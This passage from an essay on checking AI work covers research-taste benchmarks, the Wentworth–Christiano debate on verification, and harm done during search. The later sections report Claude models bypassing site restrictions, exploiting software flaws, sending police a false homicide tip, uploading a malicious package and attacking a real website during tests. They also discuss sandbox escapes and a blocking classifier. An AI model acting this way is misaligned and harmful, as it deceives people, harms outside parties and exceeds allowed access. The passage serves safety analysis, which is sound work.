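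The weakness extends beyond research to engineering. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that arise during long projects. The models averaged about 51% on both kinds of research choice, and 58.1% and 35.9% on two kinds of engineering choice. These averages include several small models, so they understate what the best ones can do.

AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that these tasks are narrow. In its two case studies, agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This check is rigorous, but it requires people who have already spent months on the question.

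Comparing AI systems with people can penalize the surprising results the systems are valued for. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scored more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals by how closely they matched what human researchers in the same field chose to study. The models fell well short of the human level, even when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals. An excellent idea that no human researcher had considered would also score badly, so the result is good evidence that models choose differently from people, but weaker evidence that they choose worse.

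### Wentworth and Christiano on checking and finding

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people greatly overestimate how well they can check other people's work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), his examples are products in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and carpet. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers do not know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

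Wentworth expects the same problem when people ask AI systems to do safety research. The work would have important flaws that its users do not know to look for. He applies this to software too. A customer who hires a contractor to write part of an app could in principle have the code formally verified, but specifying exactly what the customer wants would take at least as much work as writing the code.

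He has also given a mathematical example in which checking is harder than finding. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, disagrees. He argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that it is easier for people to tell that a program is useful to them than to write it. If someone submits a program and nobody can tell whether it stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

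Christiano's reply works when the finder can supply evidence along with the product, such as the prime factors of a large number or a proof that Lean's kernel can check.

This works for the example of the program that stops, but not for the refrigerator. Wentworth points out that even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best for him would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about what he values were right.

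The two also disagree about hidden flaws. Christiano accepts that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but says it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. An AI system could therefore look for flaws in another system's work and show each one to a person. Christiano looked at entries in a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour and found that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

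Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are too subtle to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to recognise, and testing the idea in fields where a demonstration settles the argument. In computer security, for example, someone can prove that a flaw exists by breaking in.

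Much of the evidence from software supports Christiano on this narrower point. Running an exploit confirms that a flaw exists, and in Omokage's tests of GPU programs, a second AI agent reproduced most of the bugs the first model had reported. But finding flaws one at a time can't establish that none are left, and proving it requires a specification.

Wentworth's argument is strongest at that point. A verifier such as Dafny's can accept a program whose specification does not match what people wanted. The hardest of the four premises to satisfy is therefore that the check covers everything that matters for safe use. Exploits do not satisfy it at all, because checking that an exploit works does not measure the harm it does.

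How serious this is depends on how much assurance people need. Christiano argues that delegation can be worthwhile even if checks catch only some of the problems. A reasonable chance of getting caught deters many people from fraud, and an ordinary program with a few bugs can still be useful. Catching only some problems is not enough where one undetected fault could be catastrophic.

### Harm before the check

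Checking the final product cannot undo harm that the search has already done. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are more dangerous when they act immediately in an environment. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the same problem as *selective discovery*, which means finding good candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. A robot designer, for example, wants to find a good control program without testing any that make the robot break itself.

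In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude had used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". The police would have received the tip even if an evaluator had marked Claude's final answer as correct.

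Anthropic considered these actions less severe than some earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the actions happened both in tests and in the company's internal use, and that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The more serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

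In Anthropic's assessment, the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. A search can therefore do harm while pursuing exactly the result its users asked for. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so developers cannot count on a model to notice that a test has become real and stop.

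The standard protection is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. It suits searches like FunSearch, whose candidate programs need only a processor and some memory. The evaluator can run each program without any internet connection and take nothing from it but a list of numbers. A sandbox gives much less protection when the task itself requires contact with the outside world:

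| Possible harm | Does a sandbox prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Candidate code deletes files on the computer running the search | Yes, if the sandbox has no flaws and people set it up properly |
| An agent attacks an outside website | Yes, if the agent has no connection; not reliably if its task needs the web |
| A laboratory makes a dangerous substance in order to test it | No, because the test takes place in the physical world |
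| Someone uses the finished artifact to cause harm | No, because the artifact has left the sandbox |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes two ways a sandbox can fail. In an escape, the model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should not. In a misconfiguration, people have set up the sandbox wrongly. Anthropic searched records of its recent internal evaluations and found no escapes from its own sandbox software. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. This is encouraging evidence about the software, but the incidents in the cybersecurity tests show how much a sandbox depends on the people who set it up.

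Anthropic has since added a *classifier*, a program that examines a model's actions during a test. If an action looks like an attempt to break out, the classifier blocks it before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This applies checking before use to the individual steps of the search as well as the finished product. The classifier is a much weaker check than a proof kernel, because it has to infer the purpose of an action and will sometimes be wrong. If it caught 99% of harmful attempts and its errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts.
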